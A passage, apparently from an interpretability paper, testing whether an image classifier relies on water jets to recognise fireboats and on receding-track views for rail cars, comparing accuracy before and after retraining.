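Naming the concept also allows a more specific prediction. If a classifier uses water jets to recognise fireboats, it should make most of its mistakes on fireboats without a jet, and retraining it to rely less on jets should help mainly with images without one. In the experiment with the planted water jet, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. A general benefit from extra training images would be less likely to produce this pattern, although images without a jet also had more room to improve.

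The improvement for freight and passenger cars is much weaker evidence. After retraining against the view down a receding track, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the original classifier misclassified only one of the 28 freight cars with such a view, and correcting that one error would raise the average by 0.9 points. The retraining therefore adds very little to the evidence from the counterfactual images.
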